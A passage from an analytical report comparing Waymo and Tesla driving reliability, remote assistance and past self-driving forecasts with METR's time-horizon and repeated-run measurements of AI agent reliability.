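Waymo's cars probably ask for help more often than once every 206 miles, but people answer no more than once every few miles. The company's California cars stopped for help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or once every 206 miles. California's utilities commission defines a stoppage as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. If the quarterly count uses that definition, it omits every request that staff answered quickly or that came from a moving car. The limit on answers comes from staffing.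 If an answer takes 30 seconds of an agent's time, 70 agents could answer at most one request for every 2.8 miles of driving.

Waymo objects that some cars counted as stopped would have moved on without help. The objection is fair, but the company could resolve the uncertainty by publishing how many requests for help its cars make and how often the response changed what the car did.

During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, cars waited at dark junctions for answers from overstretched staff, which shows how much the service can depend on those answers. Waymo (2026) told the commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area over 11 hours and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the rest people had to retrieve the car. Some of the stops were unrelated to the dark traffic lights. The company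 has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark lights and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that the cars send fewer requests.

Staff numbers can limit the size of the service. Zoox told Markey that if its staff are too busy, it may add staff, move work to another centre or put fewer robotaxis on the road.

### Whether the driver has only moved out of sight

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's AI work on driving, argues in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that driverless-car companies have moved the person out of passengers' sight rather than removed them. If so, a driverless fleet's record reflects the combined performance of a machine and a human, as a supervised car's does.

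The companies reply that remote staff advise and do not drive, and the delays support this. Data takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. A car at 30 miles an hour covers 13 to 22 feet during the round trip alone. A full answer takes seconds, and the car travels 44 feet each second. Even an agent at an American centre could not brake in time for a child who runs out from behind a parked car.

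So the objection fails for sudden emergencies. It is stronger for slow decisions, such as whether to enter a dark junction or pass a bus, because an agent then has time to prevent or cause a mistake. Waymo says its cars refuse unsafe suggestions and that it tests this in every release, yet in January a car accepted an agent's wrong answer and passed a school bus. A car can check a suggested path against nearby objects more easily than it can check an answer about what a bus's lights mean.

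Markey's office worries that delays and foreign driving licences make the advice less reliable. The agent in the school-bus case was in Michigan, so distance or a foreign licence is unlikely to explain that case. When a car is stopped, getting the right answer matters much more than getting it a tenth of a second sooner, but Waymo has not published an error rate for its agents.

TÜV SÜD also audited this programme. The auditors spent several days at a remote assistance site, reviewed training and daily practice, and confirmed that Waymo follows the industry's guide to remote assistance. According to Waymo's letter, they also assessed whether the work counts as assistance rather than remote driving. The audit supports the claim that the staff do not drive the cars, but in its accounts of the audit Waymo does not mention any measurement of how often the staff are wrong or how often the cars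 need their help.

Some problems also need a person at the scene. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who scanned a code on a stopped Waymo, spoke to its staff and drove it into a garage. This took less than three minutes, which is quick for a stranded car but would be a very long delay for an emergency vehicle behind it.

It is uncertain how much these people affect the crash record. Waymo's California cars had 201 collisions in the quarter when they stopped for help 161,824 times. Without human advice, the number of collisions would have doubled if even one in 800 of those stops had ended in one. But a car that gets no answer normally waits or looks for somewhere to pull over, so removing the staff would probably have caused many more blocked streets and only a few more crashes.

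### The model or the assembly

No company has published an experiment that removes one part of the system at a time, and the crash rate alone cannot separate them. As a simplification, it is the product of three quantities:

crashes per mile = *h* × *b* × *m*

Here *h* is the number of hazards the car meets per mile, *b* is the share of hazards for which the model plans a bad path, and *m* is the share of bad paths that the checks miss. Operating limits mainly reduce *h*, better models reduce *b*, and better checks reduce *m*.

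The same public collision record could come from a reliable model with weak checks or a much less reliable model with strong ones. Waymo's California cars averaged 166,000 miles between collisions. If every collision followed from a bad path and the checks caught 99% of bad paths, the model planned one every 1,660 miles. If the checks caught half, it planned one every 83,000 miles, which makes it 50 times as reliable.

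The best indirect evidence in favour of the models is that Waymo now relies on them more. The company says it has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, and that data now determines what matters in a scene, instead of rules based on human assumptions. Its posts don't date the change precisely, but Waymo's advantage in injury crashes held steady as its fleet grew, so there is no sign that relying more on learning made the cars less safe. If the hand-written parts had been mainly responsible for the cars' safety, replacing them should have been risky. However, Waymo also changed its maps, tests and checks over the years, so the steady record doesn't isolate the effect of the models.

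The reconstructed crashes in Chandler suggest the same thing. In those simulations, Waymo's software prevented about as many collisions as an always-attentive driver would have, without remote staff or the benefit of avoiding difficult roads. However, the system still included its onboard checks, and the software was an older version. Autoware, whose planner is largely hand-written, failed in simulation. This is weaker evidence, but it suggests that good rules and perfect perception are not enough by themselves.

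Tesla's cars don't use lidar, but the company also limits where and when they drive and lets remote staff take control, so their early record doesn't show what the learned model can do on its own either.

Waymo gives much of the credit for its reliability to the system around the learned model. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot click "refresh". Waymo has a commercial reason to say this, because if better AI were enough, newer rivals could catch up without repeating its 15 years of work. But its recalls support the point, because when the models failed on flooded roads and freeway closures, the company protected the public by restricting where the cars could go.

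The learned models probably deserve most of the credit for routine driving and for split-second reactions, which no remote person could supply. The very low rate of serious crashes should be credited to the whole system until someone shows otherwise. Waymo could reduce the uncertainty without endangering anyone by publishing how often the validation layer rejects a path and by rerunning its simulated conflicts with that layer switched off.

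## How long it took and how well it was predicted

Building and testing everything around the learned models took far longer than getting a car to drive itself. Engineers demonstrated self-driving on public roads in the 1980s, but the public could not hail a driverless taxi until 2020.

### From a faultless ride to a taxi service

Andrej Karpathy told Patel that Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalls hearing Ernst Dickmanns announce in 1987 that a vehicle had driven itself at 90 km/h on the autobahn outside Munich. Google began its project in secret in 2009, according to the Associated Press's *Waymo’s robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). In about 2014, a friend who worked there took Karpathy around Palo Alto in one of its cars. The drive was perfect, and he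 thought the technology was very close.

One perfect ride is very weak evidence of reliability. Even a car that fails on 95% of its rides has a 5% chance of giving a perfect demonstration. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 faultless rides in a row to show that fewer than 1% of rides fail.

In May 2019, Brooks wrote that every self-driving car on public roads still had a safety person aboard, and that only 400 approved people could use Waymo's trial in Phoenix. Waymo opened its driverless service there in 2020, according to EVMagz (2026). Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* reports that the company's cars passed a million rider-only miles in January 2023. By June 2026, the total had reached 271.3 million.

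How long self-driving "took" therefore depends on the milestone.

| Milestone | Reached | Years after Google's start |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless demonstration ride | about 2014 | 5 |
| First public driverless service | 2020 | 11 |
| Proof of fewer injury crashes than human drivers | by October 2023 | 14 |
| Proof of fewer serious-injury crashes | by September 2025 | 16 |
| Proof of fewer deaths | late 2028 at the earliest, at the present pace | 19 |
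| Wide availability | not yet | more than 17 |

The dates given for proof are when the cars had driven enough miles to provide it, and the analyses came later. Waymo's first 7.1 million miles were enough to show a reduction in injuries of any severity. Waymo (2026) reports a tenfold reduction in serious-injury crashes over 127 million miles, a total the fleet reached in September 2025. Human drivers would have had about 27 such crashes over that distance, so luck cannot explain the difference. In August 2026, a third person died in a crash involving a Waymo, which raised the mileage needed to show a reduction in deaths. The fleet would now have to reach about 710 million miles before a fourth death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below the national rate.

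### Wide availability

Opening a new city has become much faster. Waymo took about four years to expand from Phoenix to San Francisco, its second city, but in February 2026 it opened four cities on the same day. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) calls removing the driver in a new city "routine". In Miami, the company started driving without a human driver in November 2025 and took its first public riders two months later.

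However, cities described as "open" are often only partly open. Engadget's *Waymo will start offering robotaxi rides in four more cities* (2026) reports that only a small number of invited people could ride at first in the four cities that opened in February. San Antonio, one of the four, opened to everyone on 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

The cars are also concentrated in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates for each metropolitan area at the start of September. San Francisco had more than 1,200 cars, Los Angeles more than 900 and Phoenix more than 500, which together made up about 70% of the fleet. Houston had just over 50, in a service area of 130 square kilometres that covered less than a tenth of the city.

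Waymo's fleet drives about 4 million miles a week, or roughly one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive. It would have to double its mileage seven more times to reach 1%. Karpathy disputes that self-driving took a decade, because the work began in the 1980s and, by his standard, will end only when people no longer need a driving licence.

### The march of nines

Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, explains the gap between demonstration and product as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has the first nine, and then "every single nine is a constant amount of work." If *w* is the work needed for one nine, then after an amount of work *W* the failure rate has fallen to

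failure rate = starting rate × 10^(−*W*/*w*)

This is a claim about effort, and nobody outside the companies can test it directly, because no company publishes how many engineering hours each nine took. Public data can only show whether nines arrive at a steady pace, which also depends on staffing. A company that doubles its staff might get the next nine in half the time.

The work also can't be measured in miles driven. If engineers need 100 failures to understand what is going wrong, they need 100,000 miles of driving when the car fails once every 1,000 miles, and a million miles when it fails once every 10,000. Each nine therefore takes ten times as much driving as the one before. The work per nine can stay constant only if the company becomes ten times as efficient at finding rare failures with each nine, for example by using a bigger fleet or better simulation.

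Karpathy estimates that Tesla went through "maybe three nines or two nines" of reliability in five years, which works out to one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. He is recalling this from memory, says he is uncertain, and doesn't give a unit or define failure.

### California's disengagement reports

For years the only standard public measure of progress came from California. Since 2014 the state has required companies to report each disengagement, in which a safety driver takes over from a test car because of a technical failure or another concern. The number of miles driven per disengagement appears to measure reliability.

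Waymo drove 5,128 miles per disengagement in 2016 and 5,596 in 2017, according to The Robot Report, and about 11,000 in 2018, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the best rate in 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles, or one every 13,200 miles. The best rate therefore improved 2.6-fold, or 0.41 nines, from 2016 to 2019. At that pace, a full nine (a tenfold improvement) would take more than seven years.

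The figures after 2019 are a reason not to rely on that pace. Cruise averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020 and more than 60,000 in the second half of the year, according to The Robot Report (2021). Three years later it lost its permits, and its crash record was probably no better than human drivers'. Waymo went only about 10,000 miles per disengagement in 2024, according to a reader's comment in calvinfo's thread *2026 Predictions Scorecard*. If that figure is right, Waymo did no better on this measure than it had in 2018, even though by 2024 it was carrying passengers without a driver.

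One reason is that the reports cover only testing. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) explains that companies need not report disengagements in their commercial service. Once a car drives well enough to work as a taxi, its miles are no longer included in the data, and the remaining test miles may be on harder roads or with newer software. According to Consumer Watchdog, Waymo logged 3.3 million test miles in California in the 2025 reports. By Hubbard's figures, its taxis drove ten times that distance there in one quarter of 2026.

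Claims Journal (2020) notes that the companies also report on themselves and complain that the data have little value. Teams differ in what they count. In 2019 Brooks cited Uber's goal of one intervention every 13 miles, which Uber was far from meeting while Waymo reported one every 11,000. Uber's cars were probably much worse than Waymo's, but hardly 800 times worse. Many disengagements don't involve the driving model. Of Waymo's 63 in 2017, 13 came from hardware problems. *Safety Case Templates* points out that the rate can even improve with no change to the car, if drivers come to trust it and take over less often.

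Better statistics cannot fix this problem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* fitted several models of software failure to 51 months of Waymo's reports and improved their forecasts by correcting for the errors in earlier ones. But the models forecast how often a person will take over, which depends on the person as well as the car. In February 2026 the California DMV proposed replacing the reports with other measures, including hard braking, traffic violations and cars that get stuck.

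### Tesla's distance between failures

Tesla owners who use Full Self-Driving (Supervised) volunteer to log each time they have to take over in the FSD Community Tracker. They mark a takeover as critical if the car was about to crash, run a red light or do something else unsafe. In July 2025 the latest version went about 340 miles between critical takeovers, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla CEO Elon Musk has pointed to the tracker as proof of progress but refuses to share Tesla's own data.

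METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the tracker's data in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* to convert the distance between disengagements into a time horizon, the length of drive that the system completes half the time. METR gave equal weight to city and highway miles, and assumed speeds of 30 miles an hour in the city and 60 on the highway. It also assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of failing in the next mile is the same however far the car has already gone. A car that averages *m* miles between failures then completes a drive of *d* miles with probability exp(−*d*/*m*), which equals one half when *d* = *m* × ln 2, or about 0.69*m*. A car that averages 340 miles between failures has an even chance of completing 236 miles, or about six hours of this mixed driving.

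By this measure, Tesla's system doubled its time horizon about every 20 months, the slowest progress among the tasks METR compared. Under the same assumption, the chance of failure on a drive of length *d*, if *d* is much shorter than *m*, is almost exactly *d*/*m*, so doubling *m* halves it. Adding a nine of reliability means cutting failures tenfold, which takes log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or about five and a half years at 20 months each. With *m* at 340 miles, the car fails on 2.9% of ten-mile trips. At METR's pace, that would fall to 0.29% in about 2031.

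That pace has not held. Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, extended the series to June 2026.

| Tesla software version | Miles between critical disengagements |
|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 |
| 11.4.4 | 208 |
| 12.6.4 | 209 |
| 13.2.9 | 395 |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 |
| 14, all releases to June 2026 | 1,950 |

The distance roughly tripled in the three years to version 13.2.9, released in May 2025. That is a doubling every 22 months, close to METR's figure. The distance then grew fivefold in about a year. Roth gives recent versions more weight and gets a doubling time of 0.97 years, or 3.2 years for each added nine of reliability.

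Roth's estimate rests on only six data points, and the last two overlap. The tracker's figures can also mislead when drivers have logged few miles. Version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements when a few early users had it, but that figure appeared to drop sharply after a wider release. Only 17 drivers had usable data for both versions 13 and 14, but 12 of them did at least as well on 14, so the drop was probably noise. METR also warns that owners may use the system only where they know it works well.

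| Record | Doubling time | Time per nine |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's recollection of Tesla, 2017–2022 | 6–9 months | 1.7–2.5 years |
| Best California disengagement rate, 2016–2019 | 26 months | 7.3 years |
| Tesla tracker, METR | 20 months | 5.5 years |
| Tesla tracker to June 2026, Roth | 12 months | 3.2 years |

A nine takes years in all the records, but the number of years varies by a factor of four, and Tesla's progress shows no steady pace. The records are therefore weak evidence that the march of nines is a law, though they support Karpathy's broader point that a good demonstration can be many years from a product. A hypothetical prototype that injures someone every 1,000 miles would need another 2.4 nines to match human drivers, which would take four to six years at Karpathy's pace and about 13 at METR's.

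Waymo's recent record fits a pattern of steady improvement even less well. Its cumulative injury rate is no lower now than it was in October 2023. The early rate is based on only three crashes, but even so, an improvement of even half a nine since then is unlikely. The company spent those years extending the service to more cities, longer hours and faster roads, and that effort does not show up as a lower injury rate.

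A supervised car's reliability also doesn't show when a company can remove the driver. Tesla began removing its monitors in Austin in January 2026, when its customers' cars were still far short of 48,000 miles between critical disengagements. Roth assumes that Waymo removed its drivers at about that distance, and projects that Tesla will reach it around 2031. Tesla's driverless cars have had at most a few injury crashes in the 3.1 million miles they have driven since the monitors were removed. Robotaxis work in chosen areas with help from remote staff, so they can be ready years before the same company's software is safe on every road.

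### Company promises

Around 2017, car and technology executives made many public promises about self-driving. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 of them. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by Brooks's count none had been kept, even late.

Brooks chose the predictions and judges them strictly. He doesn't count a car as driverless if it can ask remote staff for help, so another judge might count a few of the later predictions as correct. The 18 misses are also not independent evidence, because the executives were all betting on the same technology, which came late.

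Chris Urmson, who led Google's project before it became Waymo, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a licence. By 2019 he expected them to spread over 30 to 50 years. In interviews that a reader quotes under Brooks's 2019 post, he also correctly forecast small deployments within five years, but his forecast of tens of thousands of vehicles in the same period was much too high. Waymo has about 4,000 in late 2026.

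Musk's promises are the most specific. All but one of those in the table come from Brooks's posts. The exception, about customers' cars, comes from Electrek.

| Made in | Promise | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017 | Missed |
| 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Missed |
| 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in their cars | about 2019 | Missed |
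| 2019 | A million cars that need nobody's attention | 2020 | Missed |
| 2025 | Customers' cars drive unsupervised | end of 2025 | Missed |
| 2025 | 500 robotaxis in Austin | end of 2025 | Cut within weeks to about 60 |

For ten years, Musk's target date for self-driving was never more than about two years away. His missed targets are weak evidence of how hard self-driving is, because he would have said much the same whether the technology was two years away or ten. Brooks was more accurate about Musk's 2019 promise, predicting that there would be no Tesla taxis without a safety driver on 31 December 2020.

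Waymo has been much more reliable about launches. It said in 2025 that it would open five more cities in 2026, and it had opened them by the end of February. It has been less reliable about passenger numbers. EVMagz quotes its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, saying the company was on track for over a million rides a week by the end of the year, but in November it was providing a little more than half that.

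### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table gives the main ones about driverless taxis, from *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026).

| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in one major US city, with fixed stops and restricted hours | 2021 | Waymo opened in Phoenix in 2020 |
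| The same in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 metropolitan areas in February 2026 |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | 15 metropolitan areas by October 2026 |
| Taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco, 2024 |
| Taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

The 10-city prediction was very good, and the 50-city one will almost certainly hold. The Phoenix prediction is borderline, because the service came slightly early but ran in suburbs such as Chandler. The fourth prediction looks clearly wrong. Brooks concedes that San Francisco has a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than predicted. But he puts it in "hemming and hawing", a category he added later for things that seem to have happened but aren't what people were promised,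 because people help the cars remotely and the cars often won't stop exactly where a passenger wants.

A reader in calvinfo's thread calls this rules lawyering, and argues that one disengagement every 10,000 miles is rare enough to count as self-driving. That figure isn't relevant, because it covers test cars with a driver aboard and leaves out remote help. Waymo's California taxis stop for help about once every 200 miles. But the remote staff don't steer, and the 2018 prediction was about a taxi service, which San Francisco clearly has. Most outside judges would probably call the prediction eight years too pessimistic.

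This form of prediction also makes the forecaster look good. "No earlier than 2032" can fail only if the thing happens before then, so someone who chose absurdly late dates for technologies that never arrived would have a perfect record. Predictions that something will happen by a given year are a better test of whether the forecaster is too optimistic. Brooks made one for driverless cars, predicting that some major city would ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031. He now says that prediction is in grave danger, since hardly any city has considered the idea.

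More recent judgements have been too pessimistic. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was not on a path to a real service, but Tesla began driverless rides that month. In the middle of the year he expected Waymo to grow from five cities to 10 in 2026, but it had reached 15 by late October.

### Christiano's bets

In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that people would be able to use self-driving ride services in 10 US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that Christiano made a dozen similar bets. Christiano put the probability at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018. Christiano lost because Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified when the bets came due.

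Christiano's account records what informed people thought in private. Most people in technology whom he asked in 2016 considered a 50% forecast too high, and three who worked on self-driving cars said it was crazy. Judging the experts by the public promises of the time therefore overstates how wrong they were. In 2023 Christiano thought that 30% to 40% would have been a sensible forecast in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%.

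Christiano also made a new forecast in July 2023. His median was two and a half years, or January 2026, for when the public could hail a self-driving car in 10 of the 50 largest US cities. The Associated Press reports that Waymo announced its tenth metropolitan area on 24 February, so on a loose reading the forecast was off by less than two months.

The prediction was further off on a stricter reading, because Orlando, one of the 10 cities, is not among the 50 largest. Counting only those 50, Waymo had passed 10 by the start of September, at most eight months late. Compton reports that Waymo began opening San Diego and Denver then to people who had signed up. If waiting lists don't count as public access, the date is probably later still.

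Some of the original bets also required the service to cover more than half of a city's commutes, allowing for bad weather. With that condition, Christiano's median estimate in 2023 was three and a half years, which points to January 2027. Waymo will almost certainly miss that date, given service areas as small as Houston's.

A median forecast should be too early about half the time, so one close result doesn't prove much skill. Christiano claimed no knowledge of the field beyond public announcements, and raised both medians within a minute of posting them. The 2016 forecast is a better guide to typical error. Reaching ten cities took about ten years, roughly 40% longer than the seven and a quarter Christiano had predicted.

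### Which way the errors ran

Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, especially before 2020 and among people who were raising money or selling cars. Karpathy attributes much of the over-prediction in AI to fundraising and attention-seeking, and the same incentives apply to self-driving cars. Optimistic predictions also get more publicity than cautious ones, so any collection of famous predictions will overrepresent them.

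But some forecasts were too pessimistic. Brooks, a known sceptic with no car to sell, expected progress later than it came in San Francisco, at Tesla and in the number of cities in 2026. A forecaster who reacted to the failed promises of 2020 by ruling out driverless taxis before 2030 would have been further off than Christiano was in 2016.

The direction of the error also depended on the milestone. People who had seen a good demonstration tended to expect a service too soon. Once Waymo had a working service in several cities, Brooks underestimated how quickly it would expand to others. Forecasts of weekly rides and of the share of a city that the cars cover are still too high.

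## How reliable general AI agents are when measured

AI agents have no equivalent of a driverless fleet's mileage, so researchers measure their reliability by giving them test tasks, counting how many they complete and fitting a curve to the results. The best-known tests find the point at which an agent succeeds half the time. Waymo's California cars go 166,000 miles between collisions, so comparing agents with them means extending the agents' curve far beyond the data, and the result depends mostly on which curve the researcher picks.

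### How METR measures a time horizon

METR developed the time horizon for software tasks and later converted Tesla's figures to it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

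The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the same tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. These professionals have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for someone who knows the code.

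Each agent attempts each task several times. METR then fits a log-logistic curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

*T*ₚ = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*)

For 80% success the term in brackets is 1/4, and for 99% it is 1/99.

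Whether an agent succeeds on a task at its 50% horizon depends in large part on which task it is. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks an agent can handle, and gives it only those, will therefore see far fewer failures than the horizon implies, much as Waymo has fewer failures because it avoids some roads.

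### Horizons of half a day and more

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured time horizon. METR estimated it at 11 hours 59 minutes for 50% success and a little over an hour for 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% figure.

The interval is wide because METR had few long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those; the rest are estimates. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning problems.

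On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. If an agent completes most of the longest tasks, the results give little basis for estimating how much longer a task would have to be for the agent to fail half the time.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical professionals.

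METR published newer measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgement. METR's staff asked them to design new tests for AI and considered none of the results useful. The older time horizons come entirely from automatically scored tasks, which are also the easiest to train on, so they probably overstate how well agents do other work of the same length.

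### A constant chance of failure

The simplest way to estimate the task length an agent can complete 99% of the time from the length it completes 50% of the time is to assume a constant hazard rate per minute of human working time, as METR did per mile for Tesla's cars. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this assumption fits METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two.

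Under a constant hazard rate, the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and the horizon at success rate *p* is

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5)

In Ord's model, an agent's horizon for 80% success is about a third of its 50% horizon. METR had measured 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

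A constant hazard rate would make sense if a long task were a chain of small steps and failing any one step meant failing the task. Human results didn't fit a constant rate so well. The people METR tested completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have completed only 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

### A chance of failure that falls

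Ord changed position after Gus Hamilton analysed the same kind of data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate rise or fall during a task. With this curve, the chance of success is

P(success) = exp(−ln 2 × (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*)

The hazard rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, usually near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had longer horizons but about the same *k*.

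A falling hazard rate helps on very long tasks, because an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail later. But if the 50% horizon stays fixed, the same curve puts more of the failures on short tasks. The horizon at success rate *p* becomes

*T*ₚ = *T*₅₀ × (ln(*p*) ÷ ln(0.5))^(1/*k*)

With *k* at 0.6, the 99% horizon is about 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon. For the agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is therefore 50 seconds instead of 14 minutes.

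Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. The log-logistic fitted only slightly better, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. The table applies all three curves to a 16-hour horizon. Its log-logistic column uses the slope that reproduces this twentyfold gap.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
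| 80% | 5 h 9 min | 2 h 25 min | 4 h 42 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 42 min | 2 h 18 min |
| 99% | 14 min | 50 seconds | 17 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 2 min |

The Weibull and log-logistic curves give 80% horizons that differ by only a factor of two. The data can't settle a difference of that size for the best models: when METR fitted Opus 4.6's results in about a dozen reasonable ways, the 80% horizons also varied by a factor of two. METR then tested how well each method predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and the Weibull did about as well as most versions of the log-logistic. Ord finds the Weibull slightly more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

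The choice of curve also changes how much progress each additional nine of reliability requires. For tasks of length *t* much shorter than the 50% horizon *T*₅₀, the Weibull failure rate is roughly proportional to (*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*, so cutting failures tenfold requires multiplying the horizon by 10^(1/*k*). With a constant hazard rate (*k* = 1), that is a factor of 10, or 3.3 doublings, as in the Tesla calculation. With *k* = 0.6, it is a factor of 46, or about 5.5 doublings. METR's horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, each nine would take a little under two years with *k* = 1 and 3.2 years with *k* = 0.6.

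The hazard rate may not fall within any one task. Ord pointed out in an earlier paper that some tasks may be harder per minute than others. If each task had its own constant hazard rate, the average across tasks would still appear to fall, because hard tasks would account for most of the failures at short lengths and easy tasks for most of the successes at long lengths. An agent that does only one easy kind of work could then have a 99% horizon far longer than 50 seconds. The Weibull figure describes a random task from METR's suite.

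### Why METR does not report 99%

METR gives several reasons for stopping at an 80% success rate. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. The result would also be much more sensitive to the choice of method and to broken tasks. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, since the 50% and 80% trends are nearly the same. That may be right, but the growth rate alone doesn't show how short the 99% horizon is today.

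The small number of tasks is alone a serious obstacle to measuring high reliability. An agent would have to complete about 300 tasks without a failure to show a failure rate below 1%, just as a car would have to complete about 300 rides. METR has 228 tasks, and they range in length from a second to more than 20 hours. Running each task many times doesn't solve the problem, because an agent that fails a task once is likely to fail it again.

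A few failures on easy tasks, some of which may be due to faults in the tasks, can change the 99% horizon more than tenfold. Models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy, so METR refitted Opus 4.6's curve as if it had completed every task under 15 minutes. The curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled the 80% horizon to over two hours. If the 80% horizon was about 70 minutes before the change and two hours after it, METR's formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds before and nearly four minutes after.

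Human time may also be the wrong scale for measuring the difficulty of short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Two of the three 99% horizons in the table fall in this range. If a 30-minute task is only slightly harder for agents than a 2-minute one, a tiny change in the measured success rate can move the horizon from one end of the range to the other.

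### Running the same task again

Researchers can measure reliability without extrapolating by giving an agent the same task several times and counting how often every attempt succeeds. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times, using software such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. All three attempts failed in 65% of the combinations of model and task, results were mixed in 22.5%, and all three succeeded in 12.5%. So when a model succeeded at a task at least once, it succeeded all three times in only 36% of cases. The best of these models completed only 38.6% of its attempts, which is well behind today's models.

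Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, made a broader attempt. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times each on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Their twelve metrics cover four aspects of reliability:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same actions in the same order, and cost about the same.
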